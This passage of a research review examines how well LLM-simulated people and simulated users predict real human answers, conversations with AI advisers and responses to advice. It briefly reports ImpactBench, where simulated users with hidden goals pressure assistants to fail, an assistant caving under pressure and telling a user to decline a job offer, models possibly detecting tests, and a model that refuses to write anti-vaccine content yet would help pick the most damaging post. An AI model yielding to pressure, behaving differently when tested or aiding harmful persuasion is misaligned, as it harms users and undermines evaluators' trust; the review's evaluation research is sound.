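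Even so, the interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals. For example, a participant who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has in effect answered a later question about having a supervisor at work. About 10% of the answers appeared outright in the transcripts, and about 41% were either stated or implied. Interviews helped most with facts and behaviour, while earlier survey answers helped most with attitudes. For advice, facts may well matter more than attitudes, because whether advice is practical often depends on a patient's job and household.

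Three of the researchers later founded Simile, the company that simulates customers for CVS Health, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues worried that earlier tests of twins suffered from leakage, because those tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments whose questions or results could already be in the model's training data. They therefore ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. In these studies, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

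| What the model had to go on | Individual accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The answers did help the model rank people, but a correlation of about 0.20 is weak. The model with no personal information scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which is about as far off as the average from roughly ten real people would be.

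Correlations were lower on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others. Whether patients take their tablets is also a question with a more socially acceptable answer.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five.

The twins stayed too close to the model's default answer, a fault the paper calls insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the answer of the person it was supposed to copy.

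They were even closer, at 0.132, to twins built from demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping. On the question about lack of control described earlier, adding the 500 answers raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

However, the comparison of distances is a harsher test of the twins than it looks. People's answers include some randomness that nothing could predict, so even a twin that captured everything knowable about a person could be closer to the demographic prediction than to the person's actual answer.

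Pooling all 19 studies, Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the paper calls representation bias. A developer who tested advice on these twins would learn least about poorer and less educated patients.

Other errors leaned consistently in one direction, and the paper groups these as ideological biases. In the study of hiring, twins accepted the use of algorithms more readily than the people they simulated did. In another study, they found targeted online advertising less intrusive. Simulated patients used to test an AI adviser may therefore trust it more than real patients would.

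The last distortion is hyper-rationality. In a study of what people know about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge, unlike the humans. Twins with this fault wouldn't misread a dose, as a person might. The twins also showed no default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, when the researchers tested it in a new way. They showed a strong one in a classic published version of the experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of it. Twins can therefore behave much more like humans in a famous experiment than in one that nobody has written about.

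### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between people's personality scores and those of their interview-based twins, while the Columbia team's average correlation is about 0.20. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams correlated different things.

Park and colleagues' main figure is a *within-person correlation*. For each person, it measures whether the twin scores high on the same traits or questions as the person does. Peng and colleagues used the across-person correlation, which compares different people on one question at a time.

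Suppose four patients rate from 1 to 10 how willing they are to take a daily tablet, to walk more and to give up salt. Each cell shows the patient's answer followed by the twin's.

| | Tablet | Walking | Salt | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 9, 7 | 4, 6 | 1, 1 | 0.87 |
| Carla | 7, 9 | 6, 4 | 1, 3 | 0.74 |
| Dev | 7, 7 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 0.96 |
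| **Across-person correlation** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |

Every twin has a high within-person correlation because the simulator correctly predicts that people would rather take a tablet than give up salt. A simulator can achieve this using only general knowledge about the questions, with no information about the individual. But a developer who used this simulator to find the patients most willing to give up salt would do no better than chance.

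Park and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Their participants played five games in which they shared or risked a few real dollars. Interview-based twins had a within-person correlation of 0.48 but an average across-person correlation of only 0.11. Twins built from five demographic facts had a higher within-person correlation, 0.56, and a lower across-person one, 0.04. The limit on across-person correlation is low here because people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44. For the personality traits, the interview twins' correlation was 0.83 within people and 0.56 across them.

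Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they ran six other models on Twin-2K-500. Within-person correlations were medium to large, but most across-person correlations were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

But 0.56 is far above 0.20, so the choice of correlation explains only part of the disagreement. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' interview twins reached an average across-person correlation of 0.57. Their method corrects for coarse answer scales, which tends to give somewhat higher values. The rest of the disagreement is probably due to the different questions. People's views on abortion or religion are fairly stable, and a two-hour interview provides plenty of clues to them. Reactions to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm are harder to predict from what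 a person said earlier.

Peng and colleagues checked this by training XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, along with all the information the twins were given. Its across-person correlation stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers seem to contain only limited information about how people would respond to the new studies, however well a model uses them. Predicting how someone will react to new advice is probably more like predicting their answers to these new questions than predicting their view on abortion.

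### Personality structure and social judgement

A twin's answers may also mean something different from a person's, even when their scores are similar. A personality questionnaire measures each trait with several questions. Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists check whether the questions cluster into the same traits in both groups, and then whether each question is about as strongly related to its trait in one group as in the other. If the strengths differ, the same score can reflect different things in the two groups.

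Zhang and Ma ran these checks on twins and their humans. The twins' answers mostly clustered into the expected five traits, with some questions out of place. The second check failed in every comparison on the Twin-2K-500 participants. More than half of the questions differed between twins and humans in how strongly they were tied to their trait, and the tie was often stronger among the twins. Neuroticism questions were among those that differed most often. A developer who used twins' neuroticism scores to select anxious patients for extra testing might select a somewhat different group than intended.

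One task in the same paper describes a vaccine to test for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on which of the five models listed in the paper was used. Someone testing vaccine advice on these twins would therefore greatly underestimate how many people need persuading.

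People usually get advice in conversation, so it matters whether twins judge a conversation as their humans would. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, using recorded video calls between strangers who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. They built twins of 710 people from other calls those people had made, then simulated first conversations between the twins in 355 pairs.

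The simulated conversations were surprisingly informative. The twins' ratings after them correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pairs liked each other, compared with 0.321 when the same model read the real conversations. The correlation disappeared when Ye and colleagues substituted another pair's conversation, so it depended on the conversation being the pair's own.

The twins were much worse at judging as particular individuals. When the model read a real call as each person, it identified which of the two had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Predicting from people's past ratings of other partners was slightly more accurate, at 56%. The twins also rated partners lower than people did, at about 4.4 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Telling a twin its human's average past rating mostly fixed this, but the twin then relied so heavily on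 that number that giving it someone else's average reduced the correlation to almost zero. Making the twins talk more like their humans didn't improve the predictions, and in a second, exploratory round it made them worse.

A simulated patient might therefore have a plausible conversation with an adviser and still come away with the wrong opinion of it.

### What better data and training can do

Defenders of digital twins reply that these faults belong to early versions. They argue that richer data, stronger models and training on human behaviour will reduce the faults, and they have evidence for each.

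Park and colleagues tested the effect of richer data by checking their own twins for Columbia's five distortions. Twins built from demographic facts showed the Columbia pattern, agreeing with the model's default answer 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When the prompt included the interview and survey answers, the twins agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The standard-deviation ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and the gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. Hyper-rationality in the money games did not decrease.

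Stronger models have also helped in one study, but not in another. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the share of survey answers that the best twins matched rose from 68.3% to 72.8%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to people's own consistency. At Columbia, Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other options, but their highest correlation, 0.232, came from their original model, GPT-4.1, set to answer less randomly.

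Training on people's answers raises accuracy further. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, on participants' interviews and answers. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of survey answers from people it had not trained on, up from 69.0% before training and higher than Claude Opus 5.5. The same training with only demographic facts reached 62.2%, so the personal data mattered here too.

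That training included other people's answers to the questions on the test. For a new adviser, the equivalent would be real patients' reactions to it, which the developer hoped to do without. Statistical correction of twins has the same requirement. The defenders need a model that learns from some studies and then predicts others. SOCRATES, a model trained on individual responses to past experiments, provides some evidence that this is possible. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that, in studies outside its training data, the distribution of its simulated answers was closer to the human one, a 26% improvement over the model it started from. That result concerns the spread of answers in a group, though, not which person gives which answer. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, the twins did worse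 than those built on GPT-4.1.

Digital twins are already somewhat useful for questions that have no data yet. On the Columbia questions, they ranked people about as well as XGBoost did after training on 180 real answers to each question. A developer who has new advice to test but can't afford a pilot might reasonably use twins to decide whom to interview first.

Training can also make a twin more accurate by making its answers less specific to the person. In the money games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a smaller average error than any of the prompted twins because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

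## Simulated users in conversation with an adviser

The twins and survey respondents described so far mostly answered questions a researcher had written. Someone who consults an AI adviser has to decide what to tell it and then interpret the reply, and a simulator has to predict both.

### Setting up a simulated user

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Its prompt usually contains a persona, a goal for the conversation and facts that the adviser can't see. To test the blood-pressure adviser, a developer might describe a 58-year-old van driver who wants to know why he feels dizzy. The hidden facts might be that he takes ibuprofen most days for his back and doesn't think of it as a medicine.

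The simulated user writes an opening message, a program passes it to the adviser, and the adviser's reply goes back to the simulated user. Each new message depends on everything the simulated user has seen:

> next message = model(persona, goal, hidden facts, conversation so far)

The adviser sees only the messages. The conversation ends when it reaches a limit or the simulated user signals that it has finished. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, limited the simulated user to five messages because 91% of the real chatbot conversations in their data were no longer than that. Afterwards, the developer can examine what the adviser did or ask the simulated user what it will do next.

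A real van driver would mention the ibuprofen only if something reminded him of it. The model's prompt lists the ibuprofen at every turn, so to imitate him the model has to leave out a fact that would obviously help.

### What 1,298 people did with medical advice

The most informative test of simulated patients comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study at Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that might arise at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible conditions for each scenario.

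The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, responded to the scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. Three groups each had help from a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

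When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

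The transcripts reveal two losses between the model's knowledge and the person's answer:

| | A relevant condition appears in |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.9% of cases |
| The conversation between the model and a person | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss arose largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message gave only partial information in 16. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, whose scenario described bleeding around the brain, reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o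 told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had suggested the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Choosing at random among the suggestions would have given about 34%, so people could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

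The participants acted out a written scenario for a small payment. Someone in real pain knows things that no scenario includes and has a much stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened and in a hurry. The percentages could be quite different for real patients.

### The same experiment with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing every patient. They adapted their prompt from the best existing work on simulated medical conversations. The prompt described a patient with no medical knowledge who had to assess their own symptoms with an AI model's help. The patient was to use everyday words, keep messages short and never invent symptoms. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and adviser, 300 in total.

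The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. On average, they chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, almost exactly what the models scored with no patient involved. Real people scored at least 12 percentage points lower than the models alone. Telling GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from using its own extensive knowledge to recognise good advice.

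The simulated patients also agreed with one another far more than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer relying on this simulation would conclude that an adviser was completely safe for some problems and useless for others, and would miss the minority who misunderstand good advice. Some of this uniformity arose because every patient in a scenario had the same prompt. Varied personas might have helped, although the survey results suggest that they wouldn't restore all of the missing variation.

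The simulated patients' scores were too high, and a developer couldn't have used them even to find the scenarios where people most needed help. For that, the scores would have had to be highest where real people also did best. For the level of care, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the two sets of scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each adviser, and the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

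### Evidence from newer advisers

Current models are much more capable than the three advisers in the Oxford study, which date from 2024. They are also better able to limit the information lost when a patient leaves out symptoms, because an adviser can ask about them.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app describe their own symptoms to a system built on Gemini. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chat, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or to one of four versions that interviewed the person before suggesting a diagnosis. They judged accuracy by whether the system's list of likely diagnoses included the one the person reported getting from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between interviews guided by doctors' standard questions and those in which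 the model chose its own.

This suggests that better interviewing can recover much of what patients leave out. But the study scored the system's list, not the patient's own conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the second loss has shrunk. It also included no simulated patients for comparison.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.5, coach 139 people through a Connect Four puzzle and 111 through an Othello puzzle. The participants then played similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the model the best next move so that differences in its skill wouldn't affect the results. People who explained their thinking to the coach tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who just asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These correlations don't show that explaining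 their thinking caused people to do better.

How a person talks also influences what the adviser says. In the same study, the coach's explanations of the position were associated with better play later, while supplying only the next move was associated with worse play. A simulated user who asks different kinds of questions than the real person would may therefore get different help, even when the adviser has the same correct answer available for both.

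### Simulated customers and the "easy mode"

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of real and simulated users, in customer service. The researchers used τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to change a flight or return an order while following company rules. τ-bench normally includes a simulated customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 of the tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every case.

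They counted behaviours mostly by matching words and patterns in the customers' messages. These are some of the differences they report:

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
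| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Real customers also got annoyed. They complained that a fee was ridiculous and asked why the agent couldn't waive it, whereas simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because simulated customers supply information early and cooperate when things go wrong.

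Simulated users who are easier to advise than real people can also hide the difference between a good adviser and a bad one. Suppose half of real patients mention their ibuprofen unprompted. An adviser that always asks about other medicines learns of the ibuprofen from 90% of patients, while one that never asks learns of it only from the 50% who mention it themselves. If every simulated patient mentions it in the first message, both advisers score 100%, and the developer has no reason to prefer the one that asks.

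Zhou and colleagues summarised each behaviour with a similarity score:

> similarity = 100 × 2 × (the lower of the two rates) / (simulated rate + human rate)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index that combines the behaviour scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

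The behaviour scores compare whole groups, so they can't detect a lack of variety between individuals. If a few real customers were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator could get a perfect score by making every simulated customer occasionally polite.

A simulator can also produce results close to those of real people without sounding like them. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with customers simulated by GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might do better with GPT-4o than with a simulator that sounds more natural.

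The simulated customers' opinions of the agent were less useful. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. Training an adviser on such ratings would reward it for satisfying simulated users that are easier to please than real people.

The people in this study were also playing assigned roles, and they came from one mostly English-speaking American population. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical conversations. Patients could well differ more from simulated users than these customers did, because working out which symptoms matter is harder than copying an order number.

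### Drawing out behaviour and predicting reactions

How realistic a simulated user needs to be depends on what the developer wants to learn. It only has to draw out the adviser's behaviour if the developer wants to know, for example, whether the adviser ever tells someone to stop taking a medicine. Learning whether the patient would then stop requires a simulated user that predicts human behaviour.

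In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who works on tests of model behaviour, called for tests of how AI affects people's control over their own beliefs and actions. In a later comment, Steinhardt separated the question of whether an AI behaviour has a psychological effect on people from the question of how prone a given model is to that behaviour. Steinhardt would use existing psychology, long-term studies of real people and expert judgement to answer the first, and simulation to answer the second. The simulated people would then only need to resemble real ones closely enough to bring out the same behaviour from the model over a short conversation, and nobody would have to simulate the long-term effects.

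Simulation lets evaluators test every model in the same situations, and an outside evaluator can do this without having millions of users. But multiplying how often an adviser behaves badly by the average harm of that behaviour can give the wrong forecast. Suppose 10% of users press an adviser for reassurance, and it wrongly reassures 20% of them and nobody else. Across all users, that is 2% of conversations. Suppose also that false reassurance would harm half of the users who press for it and nobody else, which is 5% of all users. Multiplying 2% by 5% gives a forecast that 0.1% of users come to harm. The true figure is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%, because the users who prompt false reassurance are also the ones it harms. Steinhardt would use long-term studies to check that the two estimates combine as expected, and this kind of error is a good reason to do so.

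ImpactBench, the set of simulated conversations with teenagers and adults, is designed to draw out the assistant's behaviour. A language model writes three basic scenarios for each of 809 measures of how an assistant might help or harm someone, then adapts each scenario for a teenager and an adult. Each scenario gives the simulated user a persona, an ordinary goal and a hidden goal of making the assistant fail. It also includes *anchors*, which are moves the simulated user must make at particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course, and the measure is whether the assistant still invites the learner to weigh up their own interests. An anchor might have the learner stress at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.

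Before each message, the simulated user privately plans how to reach the next anchor while responding to the assistant's last message. A conversation has at most six turns, and another language model then judges whether the behaviour occurred.

Anchors probably make the users somewhat less natural, but they make the test more consistent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the same scenarios repeatedly and checked whether the conversations covered the planned points. The results differed between runs 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them. Adding typing errors to make the users look more human had no clear effect on the number of failures found. Ten internal experts rated the users' realism at 3.07 out of 4 on average, which seems good enough for this purpose.

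The ten assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In one case, a simulated user was weighing a job offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped compare the options, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. These percentages don't show how often such behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. A simulated user can reveal that Terra gives in under pressure, but a developer would have to study real people to learn how many would turn down the job after getting this advice.

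To draw out an adviser's behaviour, a simulated user still has to be realistic in the ways that the adviser responds to. If a simulated patient volunteers every symptom, for example, the test won't show that the adviser forgets to ask. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule out that this had affected their results.

### Making simulated users more faithful

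Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic by telling the model how real users behave, using a persona prompt based on their own findings. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, some behaviours became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with real customers.

Suh and colleagues had more success by training the simulator on messages that people had sent to chatbots. To test how useful different simulators were, they trained the same small assistant with each one, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58%.

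Personas and real opening messages made the role-playing simulators more useful in automated tests, but they still fell short of the trained simulator. Using larger models for the role-playing didn't make up the difference, whereas a larger trained simulator produced a better assistant. The trained simulator's advantage was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding, where the user's manner matters less. Most advice is probably closer to open-ended work.

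The result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that four specialised simulators were no better than general models. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained in nearly the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator. But the customer-service tasks require a simulator to follow detailed instructions, and UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues' simulator only had to pursue a general goal in the kind of chat it was trained on. A simulated patient has to both talk like a patient and keep to a particular medical history.

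*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to describe the user. The model reads a real conversation and writes a description of the person's task and habits. A simulator acts out the description, and a judge model compares the result with the original conversation and lists what is missing. The first model then revises its description and learns from the revision. After training, the descriptions were much more concrete. They might specify, for example, that a user reveals requirements one at a time.

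The trained model's descriptions scored 4.95 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how closely the simulated conversation resembled the real one, compared with 3.90 for descriptions written by GPT-5.5. The simulated users also differed from one another in more realistic ways. Mehri and colleagues then used a person's habits from one conversation to simulate another of that person's conversations, which worked modestly better than using a stranger's habits. Even a stranger's habits worked much better than no description, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model behave less like an assistant.

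Both methods learn from transcripts, which record only what people typed. The second loss in the Oxford study happened after the conversation, when people set aside a correct suggestion and wrote down something else. A simulator could reproduce every message and still not predict that. To learn how people respond to advice, researchers have to ask them afterwards, as a UK trial of personal advice did.

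## Predicting how much a message changes people

To measure the effect of advice, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who didn't, not just question the recipients afterwards. A simulator can copy such an experiment for little money. Researchers have mostly tested simulators on short texts, such as an argument or a reminder, because many published experiments on these texts provide real results to check the predictions against. A simulator that can't predict the effect of one paragraph is unlikely to predict the effect of a long talk with an adviser.

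### Running both arms of an experiment

The researcher prompts a language model to play a set of personas. Each persona reads the message and answers a question, such as how likely they are to take their tablets tomorrow. In a separate session, the same persona answers the question without having read the message. The simulated treatment effect is the first answer minus the second, averaged over all the personas.

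*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT to simulate answers to a survey about inflation. It describes getting answers from the same person with and without a message as a major advantage over real experiments. But subtracting one answer from the other only shows the message's effect if the model simulates the same person both times, and Lin and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it does.

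### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a large test of this procedure in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes the real effects more trustworthy because nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the results. The team then had GPT-4 answer as hypothetical respondents in each condition and compared the averages.

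The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

Published results in GPT-4's training data might explain this, so the team separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online before that data ended. The correlation for these studies remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper. Several well-known open models also did well, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

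GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who predicted the same results. That is impressive for a model from 2023, but it also means a developer could learn about as much by asking a group of people what they expect to happen. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

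Predicting which messages work also has harmful uses. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such content but still help someone choose the most damaging post from a list.

### Effects twice as large as the real ones

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by around a factor of two according to Bickley. A correlation doesn't show this, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

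Whether advice does any good can depend on the size of its effect. Suppose a developer has three versions of a warning about high blood pressure. As before, taking the tablets adds 2 points of health for each patient. The warning also worries everyone who reads it, which takes away 0.05 points per reader, or 50 points for every 1,000 readers. The simulator ranks the three warnings perfectly but predicts effects twice as large as the real ones.

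| | Simulated rise in adherence | Simulated net benefit per 1,000 readers | Real rise in adherence | Real net benefit per 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning A | 6 percentage points | +70 | 3 percentage points | +10 |
| Warning B | 4 percentage points | +30 | 2 percentage points | −10 |
| Warning C | 2 percentage points | −10 | 1 percentage point | −30 |

Warning B looks worthwhile in the simulation but does net harm in reality. In the simulation, it persuades 40 extra people to take their tablets, a gain of 80 points. In reality, it persuades only 20, and the 40 points gained are fewer than the points lost by worrying everyone else.

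Halving every simulated effect works in this example because the simulator exaggerates the effects of all three warnings by the same factor. Real exaggeration probably varies from one message to another, so halving would still give wrong estimates for some messages. A developer who runs a small human trial could do better by combining its results with the simulated data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares estimators for doing this.

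Nobody has fully explained the exaggeration. Part of the reason may be that people skim or ignore what they are shown, while a model processes every word. If half the people shown a message ignored it, but the simulation had everyone reading it, the simulated effect would be twice the real one.

### Choosing between similar messages

The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some opinions are much easier to shift than others. A model can therefore get a high correlation by predicting larger shifts on the easier subjects, even if it doesn't distinguish good messages from bad ones. Suppose three messages about an unfamiliar tax shift opinion by 10, 11 and 12 points, and three about abortion shift it by 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 24, 22 and 20 for the tax and 6, 4 and 2 for abortion ranks the messages backwards within each subject, but its correlation across all six is 0.94.

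GPT-4 surely did better than that, but a developer choosing between ten reminders needs a test in which all the messages have the same aim. Megastudies come closer to this, because researchers randomly assign a very large group of people to one of many interventions and measure the same outcomes for all of them. Ashokkumar's team assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations there were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so at least part of the difficulty lies in the task. When every message has a similar effect, small random errors in the human data can change which one appears most effective.

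### What the 78% for field experiments counts

Developers care about what people do, which field experiments measure in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, covering subjects such as job training, household finance and enrolment in health care. The best model, GPT-4o, got 78% right.

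That score is based on multiple-choice answers. Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 conclusions from the papers and wrote two false versions of each. If a paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. GPT-4o read a description of the experiment and chose one of the three versions, 20 times for each conclusion, without role-playing any of the participants.

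Random guessing would score 33%, though a model that rarely guessed "no effect" might score closer to 50%, because economists seldom publish null results. Chen and colleagues also removed the size of the effect from any conclusion that gave one, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". Even a model with a perfect score would therefore predict only that all three warnings about blood pressure increase adherence, and the developer would not learn that two of them do more harm than good.

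The errors were also very consistent. GPT-4o got about 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and about 18% wrong nearly every time. Repeating the question and checking whether the answers match would therefore miss most of its mistakes. Some of the errors were associated with conclusions involving ethnicity or ethical dilemmas, depending on whether the finding was positive or negative. But the subject and tone of a conclusion explained less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

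Chen and colleagues checked for leakage by looking at papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Accuracy was higher for these papers than for those from any other year. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so the training data may have included drafts of these papers.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

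Before developers have trial results, they can only check whether the simulated people answer like real people who haven't received the advice. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined how useful that check is. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. Three small models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100.

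Li and Ji compared the models with two standard regressions fitted to human data. These are the average errors, in points:

| | Error in each person's answer | Error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models matched individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the treatment effect were about twice as large.

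Li and Ji then chose a prompt by testing several on the control group, as a developer might reasonably do. The prompt that best matched people's answers included examples from similar respondents. But it made the estimates of treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A model can predict someone's answer more accurately by copying similar people's answers, even if it doesn't capture how the message works.

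A different prompt, which had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour, predicted treatment effects best, reducing the error in eight of the nine combinations. But it also made the simulated people's actions follow their beliefs far too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among real participants. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with this one.

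Action was the hardest outcome to predict. Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue for the opposite conclusion. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, while the effects on action showed no consistent pattern. This suggests that the simulations roughly reflected what the text argued for but were poor at predicting how it would change behaviour.

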